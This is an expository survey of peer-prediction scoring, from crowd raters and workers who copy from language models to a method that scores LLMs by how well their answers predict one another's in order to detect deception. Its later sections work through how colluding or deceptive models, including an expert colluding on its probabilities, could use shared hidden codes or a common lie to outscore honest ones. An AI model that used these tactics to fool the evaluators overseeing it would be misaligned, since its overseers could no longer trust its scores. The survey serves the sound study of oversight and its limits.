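A payer that needs answers to many similar questions can detect when raters agree without doing the work, even if it doesn't know the probabilities. In *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, Dasgupta and Ghosh study raters who also choose whether to make an effort. Suppose raters check photos for buses, half the photos contain one, and a careful rater is right 80 per cent of the time. Two careful raters will agree on 68 per cent of the photos.

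In their mechanism, a rater earns 1 for agreeing with another rater on a photo, minus an estimate of how often the two would agree by chance. The simplest version compares the first rater's report on a second photo with the other rater's report on a third, and deducts 1 if they match. Honest raters agree 68% of the time on the same photo and 50% of the time on different photos, so they earn an average of $0.68-0.50=0.18$ per photo. Raters who always report a bus agree on every photo, but 1 is deducted each time, so they earn nothing. Raters who toss coins also earn nothing on average.

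If $X$ and $Y$ are the two raters' reports, with 1 for a bus and 0 for none, the average payment is

$$2\big(\mathbb E[XY]-\mathbb E[X]\,\mathbb E[Y]\big),$$

or twice their covariance. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that no equilibrium pays more than careful honesty if raters treat all the tasks alike. Only one other equilibrium pays as much, in which everyone makes an effort and then reports the opposite, and they regard it as unnatural and risky. If each rater also has some chance, however small, of being compared with a trusted rater who is honest and better than chance, the equilibria in which nobody makes an effort disappear. The payer doesn't need to know who the trusted raters are.

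A coalition can beat this mechanism by treating the tasks differently. Suppose its members report a bus when the photo's file number is even and no bus when it is odd. Two members always agree on the same photo but only half the time on different ones, so they earn 0.50. Dasgupta and Ghosh rule out collusion between paired raters by keeping their identities secret, but raters can follow a published rule without knowing who their partner is. In a large crowd with random pairing, once members make up more than 36 per cent of the raters, they earn more than they would if everyone were honest.

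An honest rater paired with a member of the colluding group earns nothing on average, whatever they think the photo shows. Honest reporting is still the best-paid way to use what they see, but if more than about 26 per cent of the crowd follows the group's rule, the rater would earn more by following it too.

*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) extends the approach to questions with more than two answers. Its Correlated Agreement mechanism also gives credit for different answers that tend to occur together, such as "good" and "excellent". No equilibrium pays more than honest reporting, and honest reporting pays strictly more than any strategy that ignores the task. The payer must know which pairs of answers are positively correlated or estimate this from reports on many tasks. According to *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction*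 (2021), two raters and two tasks are enough if the payer knows these pairs, and every lie lowers a rater's expected pay as long as no two answers are positively correlated with exactly the same set of answers. If "good" and "excellent" shared the same set, a rater could swap them without losing any expected pay.

Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, seeks a stronger guarantee that honesty is best whatever strategies the other raters apply to what they observe. This guarantee does not cover the file-number rule, because raters who follow it ignore the content of the photos and still give different answers for different photos.

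### A minority that ignores the payments

*Information Elicitation from Rowdy Crowds* (Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang, 2021) considers colluders who want to sabotage the results and don't care about being paid. They see their own signals and can then submit any reports they like, including reports based on file numbers. All other raters want to earn as much as possible, and the mechanism must keep them honest whatever the colluders do.

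It pays each rater according to how much their reports reveal about another rater's. If $P(x,y)$ is the probability that the two give answers $x$ and $y$ on the same task, the measure is

$$\frac12\sum_{x,y}\big|P(x,y)-P(x)P(y)\big|.$$

For honest raters in the bus example, this equals 0.18, the same as the average payment under Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism. A rater who distorts what they saw or answers at random can only lower this value.

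The simplest version compares each rater with one other chosen at random. If adversaries make up a share $\alpha$ of the crowd, the guarantee holds only up to an error of about $4\alpha$, even with unlimited tasks. In the bus example, if 5 per cent of the crowd were adversaries, the error would be 0.20, which is more than an honest rater earns.

A better version compares each rater with every other rater on a separate batch of tasks. An adversary can then corrupt only the batches it takes part in, and a learning algorithm can estimate the true pattern from the rest. The error in this estimate shrinks towards zero as the batches grow. Honesty then becomes almost the best strategy for each rater outside the coalition, and no equilibrium in which these raters all use the same strategy pays them noticeably more.

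The algorithm that Schoenebeck and colleagues use works only if adversaries make up at most 1/900 of the crowd, so a crowd with even one adversary needs at least 900 raters. A third version, for questions with a correct answer, allows at most a third of that share. A better learning algorithm would raise the 1/900 limit without changing the payment rule.

Schoenebeck and colleagues' guarantee protects the incentives of raters outside the coalition, which Jurca and Faltings's payments do not. However, it assumes that these raters don't collude with each other and that they treat all tasks alike. It also doesn't limit what the adversaries earn, and the paper leaves detecting and punishing them to future work.

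Another defence is to check a few answers by hand. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) studies a manager who does this when an unknown group of raters is reliable and the others may report anything. The manager aims to find almost all the high-quality items while accepting few bad ones, without having to give the unreliable raters a reason to be honest.

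## Crowd workers who copy answers from the same language model

Workers who paste each question into the same language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, give matching answers because the answers come from one source. Unlike raters who label photos by file number, they don't all have to learn the same rule. A payment for agreement rewards them for matching.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, look for a score that removes this advantage. They cite an estimate that up to 40 per cent of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, used language models when asked to summarise texts. Software that detects AI writing helps little when the answer is a single yes or no. The principal here is the *requester*, who posts the questions and wants human judgements, for example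 to train a chatbot on people's preferences.

### Collusion without an agreement

In Zhang and colleagues' model, each question has a true answer $Y$, which may just be what people would typically say. A worker $i$ who thinks carefully arrives at a judgement $X_i$. The worker can also obtain a *cheap signal* $Z_i$, such as a language model's answer, with almost no effort. Careful judgements are related to cheap signals only through the true answer. Two cheap signals can be related even given the true answer, because two copies of a language model tend to make the same mistakes.

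The workers have no side contract and need not know that anyone else is copying. Each can choose any report based on $X_i$ and $Z_i$, and the requester sees only the reports. Copying has the same effect as planning to give matching answers, but the requester can't prevent it by hiding the workers' identities from one another.

The requester can ask a language model the same questions. Its answer $Z$ is a sample of what copiers are likely to report.

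### Comparing questions that the model answers alike

The file-number rule shows why such a sample helps. Raters who follow it earn a bonus because they agree less often on different photos than on the same one. If the payer compares even-numbered photos only with other even-numbered ones, the raters agree just as often on different photos as on the same one and earn nothing.

Zhang and colleagues do the same with the language model's answers. Their *conditioned correlated agreement* mechanism extends Shnayder and colleagues' Correlated Agreement mechanism. Suppose the workers decide whether online comments are toxic. The requester calculates a worker's score as follows:

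1. Obtain a label from a language model for each comment.
2. Take a comment that the worker has labelled, and choose another worker at random who has labelled it too. Add 1 if their answers agree.
3. Choose a second comment to which the model gave the same label and which the other worker has also labelled. Deduct 1 if the first worker's answer on the first comment agrees with the other worker's answer on the second.
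4. Repeat for the worker's other comments. Average the results separately for each model label, and weight each average by how common that label is.

With more than two possible answers, a pair of answers counts as agreement if the two are positively correlated among comments with the same model label. The original mechanism uses the same rule but does not group comments by label.

For two honest workers, the expected score is

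$$\frac12\sum_z\Pr(z)\sum_{x,x'}\big|\Pr(x,x'\mid z)-\Pr(x\mid z)\Pr(x'\mid z)\big|,$$

which measures how much their answers reveal about each other beyond what the model's label already reveals. Zhang and colleagues print this measure without the factor of one half, which makes their figures twice as large but does not affect comparisons.

A new calculation shows the effect when half the comments are toxic and an honest worker judges 80 per cent of comments correctly. For each comment, the language model has a usual answer, which it gives 90 per cent of the time, and it gives the opposite answer otherwise. The usual answer is correct for 70 per cent of comments. Two copiers and the requester each query the model separately.

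| Pair of workers | Agree on the same comment | Agree on any two comments | Score before conditioning | Agree on two comments with the same model label | Score after conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest workers | 0.680 | 0.500 | 0.180 | 0.518 | 0.162 |
| Two copiers | 0.820 | 0.500 | 0.320 | 0.705 | 0.115 |
| One of each | 0.596 | 0.500 | 0.096 | 0.561 | 0.035 |

Before conditioning, two copiers earn almost twice as much as two honest workers, although each copied label is right only 66 per cent of the time. Conditioning raises the deduction for copiers much more than for honest workers. The copiers still earn something because the requester's sample sometimes differs from the answer the model is most likely to give. If the model always gave the same answer to the same question, they would earn nothing.

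### What the requester must know about the shared source

The requester doesn't need to know who is copying or how many do, but its sample must account for what the copied answers have in common. Zhang and colleagues state this as two conditions. Once the requester knows $Z$, a worker's cheap signal should reveal almost nothing more about the true answer, and two workers' cheap signals should be almost independent of each other, given the true answer as well. Let $\epsilon_i$ and $\epsilon_j$ be the largest departures from the first condition for two workers and $\epsilon$ the largest departure from the second, all measured as differences in probability. With $|\Sigma|$ possible answers, define

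$$\hat\epsilon=(\epsilon+\epsilon_i+\epsilon_j)|\Sigma|^2+(\epsilon_i+\epsilon_j)|\Sigma|^3.$$

Their Theorem 4.3 shows that if the requester knows which pairs of answers count as agreement, no strategy can raise a worker's expected score more than $\hat\epsilon$ above what everyone earns when all are honest. If that score exceeds $\hat\epsilon$, *naive strategies* earn strictly less. A worker with a naive strategy reports honestly on some questions chosen at random and ignores their own judgement on the rest, either copying or guessing.

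The theorem is useful only with a very good sample. For yes-or-no questions with three equal errors, $\hat\epsilon$ is 28 times the error, so an honest score of 0.162 requires errors below 0.006. In the example, the errors are 0.029 for each worker and 0.105 for the pair, which makes $\hat\epsilon$ about 1.1. Because no score can exceed 0.5, the theorem gives no guarantee in this case.

A weaker condition is enough to deal with naive strategies alone. After conditioning, the answers of two honest workers must be more strongly correlated than those of two copiers or of a copier and an honest worker. The example satisfies this, since 0.162 is larger than both 0.115 and 0.035. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under this condition, a worker who follows a naive strategy earns less than they would if everyone were honest.

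That result compares copying with a crowd in which everyone is honest, so it doesn't mean honesty is best for a worker surrounded by copiers. In the example, an honest worker paired with a copier earns 0.035, but would earn 0.115 by copying too. If workers are paired at random, copying pays more than honesty once copiers make up about 61 per cent of the crowd, or about 27 per cent without conditioning. The requester must also set payments high enough that the extra pay for honesty covers the effort of reading the comments, and that extra pay shrinks as more workers copy.

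If the requester uses the reports to estimate which answers count as agreement, copiers can also distort that estimate. Zhang and colleagues prove that such distortion cannot raise anyone's score above the honest level if both stricter conditions hold exactly.

### How real labels compare with copied ones

Zhang and colleagues tested the conditions on two sets of human labels. In the first, workers on Mechanical Turk judged whether 3,459 comments on political news were hateful, offensive or toxic, with five workers per comment. In the second, people recruited through the research platform Prolific used a five-point scale to compare two language models' answers to the same prompt. The second set contains 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two ordinary labellers and two experts.

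Five language models (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, and the small open models Gemma, Mistral and Phi) each answered the same questions three times to supply labels for two copiers and the requester. The results may not carry over to newer models that predict human answers better.

The two stricter conditions failed. Even when all three samples came from the same model, the copied answers remained correlated after conditioning. The weaker condition held in nearly every test in which the requester sampled the model a copier used. On hatefulness, for example, the correlation measure after conditioning on GPT-4's labels was 0.029 for two copies of GPT-4 and 0.165 for two people.

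On toxicity, two people scored only slightly higher than two copies of GPT-3.5 (0.167 against 0.161). On the preference comparisons, two copies of GPT-4 scored higher than two people (0.256 against 0.225), so a crowd made up entirely of GPT-4 copiers would have outscored an honest one.

### Finding the copiers in a mixed crowd

Nobody knows which of the original workers cheated, so Zhang and colleagues treated them all as honest and replaced some with simulated cheaters. One kind copied a language model's answer to every question. Another drew answers at random in proportion to how common each was. The third gave the most common answer 90 per cent of the time and otherwise picked at random. Each kind made up between 0 and 20 per cent of the crowd.

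They compared their score with four others: simple agreement, the original Correlated Agreement mechanism, agreement counted only on answers that differed from the requester's model label, and an algorithm by Dawid and Skene. That algorithm alternates between estimating the true answers from the workers' accuracy and estimating the workers' accuracy from those answers.

The measure of success was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen original worker scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater. Guessing gives 0.5. When the copiers used GPT-4 and the requester sampled it too, the averages were these:

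| Labels | Simple agreement | Correlated Agreement | Agreement that differs from the model | Dawid and Skene | Conditioned mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatefulness | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Offensiveness | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Toxicity | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Preferences | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

The gain is small on the first three sets of labels and large on the preference comparisons, where conditioning also helped most in unfavourable crowds. In the worst tenth of trials, the conditioned mechanism's AUC was at most 0.77, while the other methods fell to 0.45 or lower, which means they tended to rank honest workers below cheaters. The conditioned mechanism did well here even though answers from two copies of GPT-4 were more correlated than answers from two people, probably because copiers were a minority and the score mostly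 compared them with honest workers.

Other methods sometimes did better than the conditioned mechanism. When workers copied from Phi, Dawid and Skene's algorithm scored 0.97 on the preference comparisons, against the mechanism's 0.93. Zhang and colleagues note that older methods work well when there are few copiers or each uses a different model, because the copiers' answers then stand out from the majority's.

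The requester does not need to run the model on every question. When copiers made up 15 per cent of the crowd, model labels for half the questions were enough to beat the original Correlated Agreement mechanism in every case except hatefulness with GPT-3.5 copiers. Labels for a fifth of the questions were sometimes enough when human and model answers differed clearly.

Some original workers scored below the average cheater, perhaps because they also cheated or received harder questions. A requester that withheld pay from workers below a fixed score would therefore punish some honest ones. The simulated cheaters never reacted to the score, so the experiments test whether the score detects cheating, not whether paying by it would make real workers honest.

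Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea on written answers, using reviews of 500 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. They had GPT-4 turn each review into 19 ratings, such as one for the paper's novelty, and then removed the part of those ratings that pointed in the same direction as the ratings of a model-written review. Comparing the remaining parts distinguished human reviewers from simulated cheaters better than comparing the original ratings did, but the theorems do not cover this version.

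### Copying from a model the requester has not sampled

If the copiers in the example use a second model that is as accurate as the requester's but makes its mistakes independently, two copiers earn 0.315 after conditioning, almost as much as without it. Two honest workers still earn 0.162. Similarly, when the requester and a copier used different models in the experiments, the copier's answers often stayed much more correlated with human answers than random answers were.

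Zhang and colleagues suggest sampling several models, calculating a score conditioned on each, and keeping the lowest. An honest worker should score reasonably well every time, while a copier should score badly at least once. In their test, where each copier picked one of two models at random and the requester had sampled both, this was again the most robust method. It does not protect a requester who did not sample the model that most copiers use.

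### Mixing copied and honest answers

Copying only some answers is a naive strategy if the worker chooses them at random. In the example, a worker who copies half the time earns 0.098 when paired with honest workers, midway between 0.162 for honest work and 0.035 for copying every answer. Partial copying therefore earns less than honest work, but it is harder to detect. The simulated copiers in the experiments copied every answer, so the reported AUCs do not measure how well the score detects workers who copy only some.

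Workers can sometimes earn more by combining their own judgement with a cheap signal on the same question than by reporting honestly. Zhang and colleagues claim that any correlation between cheap signals can make this profitable if the requester's sample misses that correlation. Their example violates their assumption that judgements and cheap signals are related only through the true answer, but the following example satisfies it. Suppose 20 per cent of comments are toxic and honest workers never misjudge one. Two workers also have access to a model that the requester has not sampled, which flags 15 per cent of comments for reasons unrelated to toxicity.

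Honest reports earn 0.32 each and copied ones 0.255. If each worker reports a comment as toxic whenever the worker or the model would flag it, they earn 0.435 each. These reports are worse than honest ones, but the extra flags match and make agreement by chance less likely. Zhang and colleagues consider such strategies impractical because a worker who has already read the comment has little reason to add a model's answer. That is true of workers who want to save effort, but those who want the highest score do have a reason to add it.

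### When the model is right

The score rewards only what honest workers know beyond the model's label, so there is little to reward when the model is right. Suppose the model in the example always leans towards the true answer but gives the opposite answer one time in ten. Copied labels are then right 90 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for a worker's own.

| Worker | Paired with an honest worker | Paired with a copier |
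|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.065 | 0.086 |
| Copier | 0.086 | 0.115 |

Copying now pays more whether the other worker copies or reads carefully, even though the requester has sampled the same model that the workers copy from. If the model also stopped giving wrong answers, both kinds of worker would earn nothing, and the score would not distinguish careful readers from workers who copied everything.

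Zhang and colleagues restrict their method to tasks where human judgement is the standard, such as stating a preference. They warn that if models become much better than people at a task, the remaining correlation between human answers may come from shared mistakes, which the score would then reward.

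## Scoring language models by how well their answers predict one another's

An evaluator who tests a language model on hard questions may have no answer key and no one available to check the answers who is as good at the questions as the model. The usual substitute is to have another model rate each answer (*LLM-as-a-judge*), but a strong model can fool a weaker judge. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses peer prediction instead. The evaluator is the principal, and the models it tests, called *participants*, are the agents. Each participant scores points when its answer helps predict the others' answers.

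In a set of slides, Qiu and colleagues introduce the idea with a puzzle that asks how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is 4. The ratio of the radii makes 3 the obvious answer, but the trip around the larger circle adds a turn. Someone who knows this can guess that many others will say 3, whereas someone who believes the answer is 3 has little reason to expect anyone to say 4. An evaluator who cannot solve the puzzle could therefore ask people to predict one another's answers and trust the better predictors.

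If the evaluator in such a test rewarded people both for predicting others and for being hard to predict, they could easily cheat by making honest predictions but answering the puzzle at random. Qiu and colleagues therefore leave the predictions to a separate model, the *expert*, and ask participants only for their answers.

### How an answer earns points

Each round uses the answers of two participants, the *source* and the *target*. The expert estimates the probability of the target's answer twice, without the source's answer and with it. If $A_s$ and $A_t$ are the two answers and $\Pr_j$ stands for expert $j$'s probabilities, the source earns

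$$\log\Pr\nolimits_j(A_t\mid A_s)-\log\Pr\nolimits_j(A_t).$$

Qiu and colleagues show the expert three earlier questions with the source's and target's answers, then the new question and the source's answer to it. They calculate the probability that the expert would produce the target's answer word for word, and don't ask it to grade anything. For the other estimate, they use a similar prompt without the source's answers. Participants explain their reasoning, which makes up most of the text and so influences the score most.

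Algorithm 1 adds up these amounts over all pairs of participants and all experts. As printed, it also pairs each answer with itself. An expert that has just read an answer can predict it almost perfectly, so these self-pairings would reward answers for being unusual. The proofs and a second version of the algorithm leave out the self-pairings, and so do the calculations below.

Suppose two participants, A and B, answer yes-or-no questions on which both answers are equally likely to be correct. Each is right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the other, so they agree on 82 per cent of the questions. Before reading A's answer, the expert gives B's answer a probability of 0.5. Afterwards it gives 0.82 to the answer that matches A's and 0.18 to the other. Using natural logarithms, A earns $\log(0.82/0.5)=0.495$ if B agrees and $\log(0.18/0.5)=-1.022$ if B disagrees. If the expert expects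 honest answers and B is honest, A's expected scores are these:

| A's report | Chance that B agrees | A's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Its honest answer | 0.82 | 0.222 |
| No answer | – | 0 |
| A random guess | 0.50 | −0.263 |
| The opposite of its honest answer | 0.18 | −0.749 |

With only two participants, an expert with correct probabilities would give A and B the same score, however different their abilities. The formula equals the logarithm of $\Pr(A_s,A_t)/[\Pr(A_s)\Pr(A_t)]$, which doesn't change if the source and the target trade places. The better predictor in the puzzle loses its advantage because the algorithm subtracts how predictable the target already was.

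A third participant makes a ranking possible. If it is right 70 per cent of the time, its expected total score is 0.104, while A and B have expected totals of 0.274 each because they are also scored against one another's more accurate answers.

### What holds when one model deviates alone

In Theorem 1, Qiu and colleagues assume that all participants and experts share the same correct beliefs about how the participants' private answers are related. Each participant can report its private answer or use a fixed rule to change it into another answer. Qiu and colleagues state that honest reporting by everyone is then an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher expected payoff.

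The reason that honesty is an equilibrium is that a false answer leads an honest expert to the wrong probabilities. If a participant replaces its answer $A_s$ with $\sigma(A_s)$, its expected loss against each target is

$$\mathbb E\left[\log\frac{\Pr(A_t\mid A_s)}{\Pr(A_t\mid\sigma(A_s))}\right]\ge0.$$

For a participant that always reports the opposite, this comes to 0.97 in the example.

The comparison with other equilibria uses *mutual information*, which measures how much one answer reveals about another. When everyone is honest, the source's expected score equals this mutual information. Changing each answer separately by a fixed rule can't increase mutual information but may leave it unchanged. For example, if both participants always reported the opposite and the expert had learned to expect this, each would again earn 0.222. Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment for photo labels has the same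 second equilibrium.

The proof covers only the participants' payoffs, and the claim fails for experts. An expert earns $\log\Pr_j(A_t\mid A_s)+\log\Pr_j(A_t)$, which rewards accurate probabilities but is also higher when the target is easy to predict. When the participants are honest, the expert in the example expects to earn −1.16. If both participants always answered yes, the expert could predict them perfectly and earn 0. Neither participant could gain by changing its answer alone, because an expert already certain of a yes would give that participant zero whether or not it changed its answer.

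Qiu and colleagues adapted their payments from a mechanism that Schoenebeck and Yu published in 2023. The original mechanism multiplies the term $\log\Pr_j(A_t)$ by three in the source's payment. With that factor, the source and the expert together expect twice the mutual information, or 0.444 in the example, if everyone is honest, and 0 if everyone always answers yes. Qiu and colleagues dropped the factor to make the scores more stable. Without it, the two together expect −0.943 if everyone is honest and 0 if everyone always answers yes.

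Another limitation, which matters for very capable models, is that a participant earns nothing for information that doesn't help predict anyone else's answer. A participant that knows it is the only one aware of a fact therefore has no reason to reveal it. In their slides, Qiu and colleagues suggest a large and diverse pool, so that no participant can be sure it is the only one to know something.

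Theorem 2 also relies on large pools, this time to allow for different beliefs. It assumes that the beliefs of the $n$ participants and $m$ experts are independent draws from the same population. Let $I_0$ be the most that one participant's answer can change the log-probability of another's under any of these beliefs, and let $L_0$ be the largest difference between the log-probabilities that two agents assign to the same answer. Write $K$ for the sum of $I_0$ and $L_0$, and $|\mathcal A|$ for the number of possible answers. The theorem requires the number of participants and the number of experts each to be at least

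$$\frac{16K}{\epsilon}\log\left(\frac K\epsilon+\frac{|\mathcal A|}{\delta}\right).$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, no agent can then expect to gain more than $\epsilon$ by deviating alone. The theorem applies to the second version of the algorithm, which averages the experts' probabilities before taking logarithms. The theorem does not compare honesty with other equilibria.

These pools are very large. In the yes-or-no example, $I_0$ is 1.02. If agents' probabilities differ by a factor of at most 1.5, then $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$ require about 910 participants and as many experts. If an answer can be any text shorter than 1,024 characters, a case Qiu and colleagues mention, the requirement exceeds a million even with the same $I_0$ and $L_0$. The proof also refers to a condition with $\epsilon^2$ in place of $\epsilon$, which would make the pools even larger. The experiments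 used only a few models at a time, so the theorem cannot explain their results.

### What a coalition could gain

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that both theorems concern only participants that deviate alone. The theorems also exclude strategies that depend on anything other than the participant's own answer. They don't cover a shared rule based on the wording of the question, like the file-number rule for photos.

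Suppose A and B stop solving the questions and answer yes whenever the question contains an even number of letters. If the expert has learned that their answers always match but hasn't learned the rule, each earns $\log 2=0.693$ instead of 0.222. Neither gains by breaking the agreement, because a mismatch would contradict the expert's prediction and bring a severe penalty.

Honest participants also lose points if only some of the pool colludes. With four participants that are each right 90 per cent of the time, the scores are these:

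| Participants that follow the rule | Each colluder's score | Each honest participant's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.665 |
| Two | 0.693 | 0.222 |
| Three | 1.386 | 0 |

When two of the four participants collude, the other two still do best by reporting honestly, because their answers help predict each other's. When three collude, the remaining honest participant earns nothing because its answer doesn't help predict anyone else's.

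This would fail if the expert could infer the rule, because its prediction from the question alone would already be correct and the source's answer would add nothing. The score therefore excludes whatever the expert can infer from the question, much as Zhang and colleagues' score excludes what the requester's model label reveals. A weaker expert can infer less, so a hidden code is more likely to work.

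The expert may also collude. In the two-participant example, suppose that before reading A's answer, the expert gives a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.5 that B will answer yes. A's expected score rises by 0.830 and the expert's falls by the same amount. The payoffs in Theorem 1 divide A's score by 2 and the expert's by 4, so A gains 0.415, the expert loses 0.208, and the two can share the net gain. They can make this gain as large as they like by moving the estimate closer to zero. Qiu and colleagues did not reward the experts in their experiments, so an expert would have lost nothing by being dishonest.

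According to the slides, the source, the target and the expert might all collude. Qiu and colleagues again propose a large and diverse pool, perhaps including humans, and compare this to how blockchains tolerate some dishonest computers. They regard the proposal as a heuristic, not a robust solution, and list resistance to collusion as future work.

### Which experts detect deception

Qiu and colleagues tested their method on 37,079 questions in 85 domains, including mathematics, law and medicine. They took the questions from existing tests, removed the multiple-choice format and used the known answers only to check the results. A run with two participants, each a model with 8 billion parameters (the values adjusted in training), took 20 to 80 GPU-hours. Having a judge rate one such model took 10 to 30 GPU-hours.

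They first checked whether better models score higher. The participants were versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion (8B), 70B and 405B parameters, and the expert was Mistral-7B. Larger models generally received higher scores, but the correlation between scores and accuracy varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.82 in biology and 0.75 in physics, but only 0.02 in the humanities. In general knowledge it was −0.56, so higher scores tended to go with lower accuracy.

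The deception tests compared copies of the same model that differed only in their instructions. Some copies answered honestly, and others had to give false but convincing answers. Qiu and colleagues used three participant models, of 2B, 8B and 27B parameters, and six experts ranging from 135M to 7B. They measured how well the scores predicted which answers were honest.

The scores predicted honesty better as participants became larger relative to the expert, and the method still worked when participants were more than 100 times the expert's size. LLM-as-a-judge did worse than random guessing when the deceptive participants were 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Adding participants or experts improved peer prediction. Qiu and colleagues got the best results from combining experts when they gave smaller ones more weight.

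They explain the advantage of weak experts by comparing the expert to a juror and the source to an informant. A juror who can solve the case alone learns little from the informant, but one who cannot relies on the informant's testimony. A false statement therefore harms the weaker juror's predictions more and lowers the informant's reward more.

Their additional tests give a less regular picture. In one, they compared scores with the correctness of individual answers from four participants of 0.5B to 8B parameters. The correlations were these:

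| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | LLM-as-a-judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135M | 0.099 | 0.035 |
| 360M | 0.098 | −0.014 |
| 0.5B | 0.195 | −0.024 |
| 1B | 0.046 | 0.120 |
| 3B | −0.042 | 0.185 |
| 7B | −0.160 | 0.238 |

Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome tend to be low, but this does not explain why they become negative. With a 7B expert, peer prediction tended to score incorrect answers higher, while a 7B judge gave the best result in the table.

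Another test paired an honest and a deceptive copy of one model and counted how often the honest copy scored higher. Several small experts did well. With SmolLM-360M as the expert, for example, the honest copy of Qwen2.5-3B scored higher on 80 per cent of the questions. But the highest figure, 81 per cent, came from a 7B expert with 1.5B participants, and the lowest, 44 per cent, came from a 3B expert with 7B participants. When Mistral-7B was the expert for copies of itself, the figure was only 53 per cent. The size gap between expert and participants therefore does not reliably predict which expert will work.

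These paired tests also depend on the expert's mistakes. An expert with consistent probabilities would give both copies the same score, so if comparing the two answers produces a difference in score, the expert's estimates must be inconsistent. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on a small set of questions with known answers, which would reveal a bad pairing if the participants behaved the same way on the remaining questions.

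Earlier theoretical work does not support using weak experts. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) proves that incentives for honest written reviews improve as the language model's predictions become more accurate. In *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024), which also scores answers by mutual information, using a smaller evaluating model made little difference to the results.

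Qiu and colleagues also checked whether their method simply rewards similarity to an honest majority. They used an honest and a deceptive version of each of three models from different families, so the honest participants were neither a majority nor copies of one another. Small experts again detected deception better. The same trend appeared when the deceptive participant was MisleadLM, which had learned to mislead people through training on human feedback and had no prompt telling it to lie.

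### One, two or three deceivers out of four

The test that comes closest to collusion used four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, of which one, two or three were deceptive. With Mistral-7B as the expert, a single deceptive participant scored lower than the honest ones, but when two or three were deceptive, they scored higher.

Qiu and colleagues repeated the test with SmolLM-360M as the expert and compared the scores in two ways. Comparing honest participants directly with deceptive ones favoured honesty when one or two were deceptive, but gave mixed results when three were. They also compared each participant's score with what it would have earned by switching between honesty and deception while the others' answers stayed the same. On this measure, honesty scored higher on average in every case.

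The second comparison is closer to a test of incentive compatibility, but an evaluator who wants to rank models needs the first. When deceivers outnumber honest participants three to one, an honest participant may gain nothing by lying and still rank below the deceivers.

Qiu and colleagues told each deceiver to write false answers that seemed extremely convincing and to avoid implausible claims such as conspiracy theories. All the deceivers received this same instruction, but it did not give them a common lie to tell. The researchers then used another prompt to remove any passages in which a participant admitted that its answer was false. The experiment therefore tests what happens when several participants deceive separately, not when they agree on what to say.

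A new calculation shows why this matters. Suppose each question has four equally likely answers, all four participants know the right one, and the expert has learned how each pair's answers are related. Deceivers can each pick a wrong answer at random, or they can all give the same randomly chosen wrong answer. The expected scores are these:

| Deceivers | Separate lies: each deceiver | Separate lies: each honest participant | Same lie: each deceiver | Same lie: each honest participant |
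|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.86 | 3.06 | 0.86 | 3.06 |
| Two | 0.59 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| Three | 0.32 | 0.86 | 3.06 | 0.86 |

Deceivers that choose their lies separately always score less than honest participants, even when the deceivers are in the majority. If they share a lie, two deceivers score the same as the honest participants, and three score more than the one remaining honest participant, although less than the 4.16 each would have received if everyone had been honest. A limit on the coalition's gain would not rule out this result, because the three outscore the honest participant without gaining anything themselves.

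Mistral-7B favoured deceivers when there were two or more of them, although they had not agreed on anything. Copies of one model given the same instruction may often make the same plausible mistake, just as crowd workers give matching answers when they copy from the same source. Imperfect predictions by the expert could also have contributed. In either case, a coalition that chose its lies deliberately could be harder to detect than these deceivers.

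The one-half threshold resembles the limit Jurca and Faltings proved for customer reports, but their proof covers every possible set of payments. The threshold here comes from one participant model and one expert, and the result changed when Qiu and colleagues used a smaller expert.

### Removing the peer or paying the evaluator

In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025), several models judge another model's answer and earn rewards for agreeing with one another. The model that wrote the answer earns more if it matches the majority of confident judges. A coalition that controls this majority can therefore decide which answers count as good, even if an honest minority disagrees.

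*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) addresses the evaluator's incentives by giving its *overseer* a larger reward for finding a higher valid lower bound on the mutual information between the agents' reports. If all agents give the same answer to every question, the mutual information is zero and the overseer gets no reward. The overseer therefore doesn't have the reason to prefer predictable answers that Qiu and colleagues' experts have. Agents can still use a hidden code, because answers that match through a code also have high mutual information.

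*Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (2026) replaces the second participant with a second attempt by the same model, and a critic compares the two answers. This leaves the model no peer to form a coalition with, but the model and the critic share the same payoff. The score measures how much the answers depend on the task, not whether they are true, so a model that always chose the option after the correct one could score as well as an honest model.

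Two other studies look at how models judge one another in practice. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) had 12 models write questions, answer them and rate each other's answers. The ratings agreed closely with accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The study examined bias and impartiality among the judges, which is not the same as resistance to a coalition. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) measures how much each judge's rating of an answer changes when the judge sees peer context instead of rating blind. An evaluator could use this measure to find judges that follow others, but it would not detect a rule the judges had learned beforehand.

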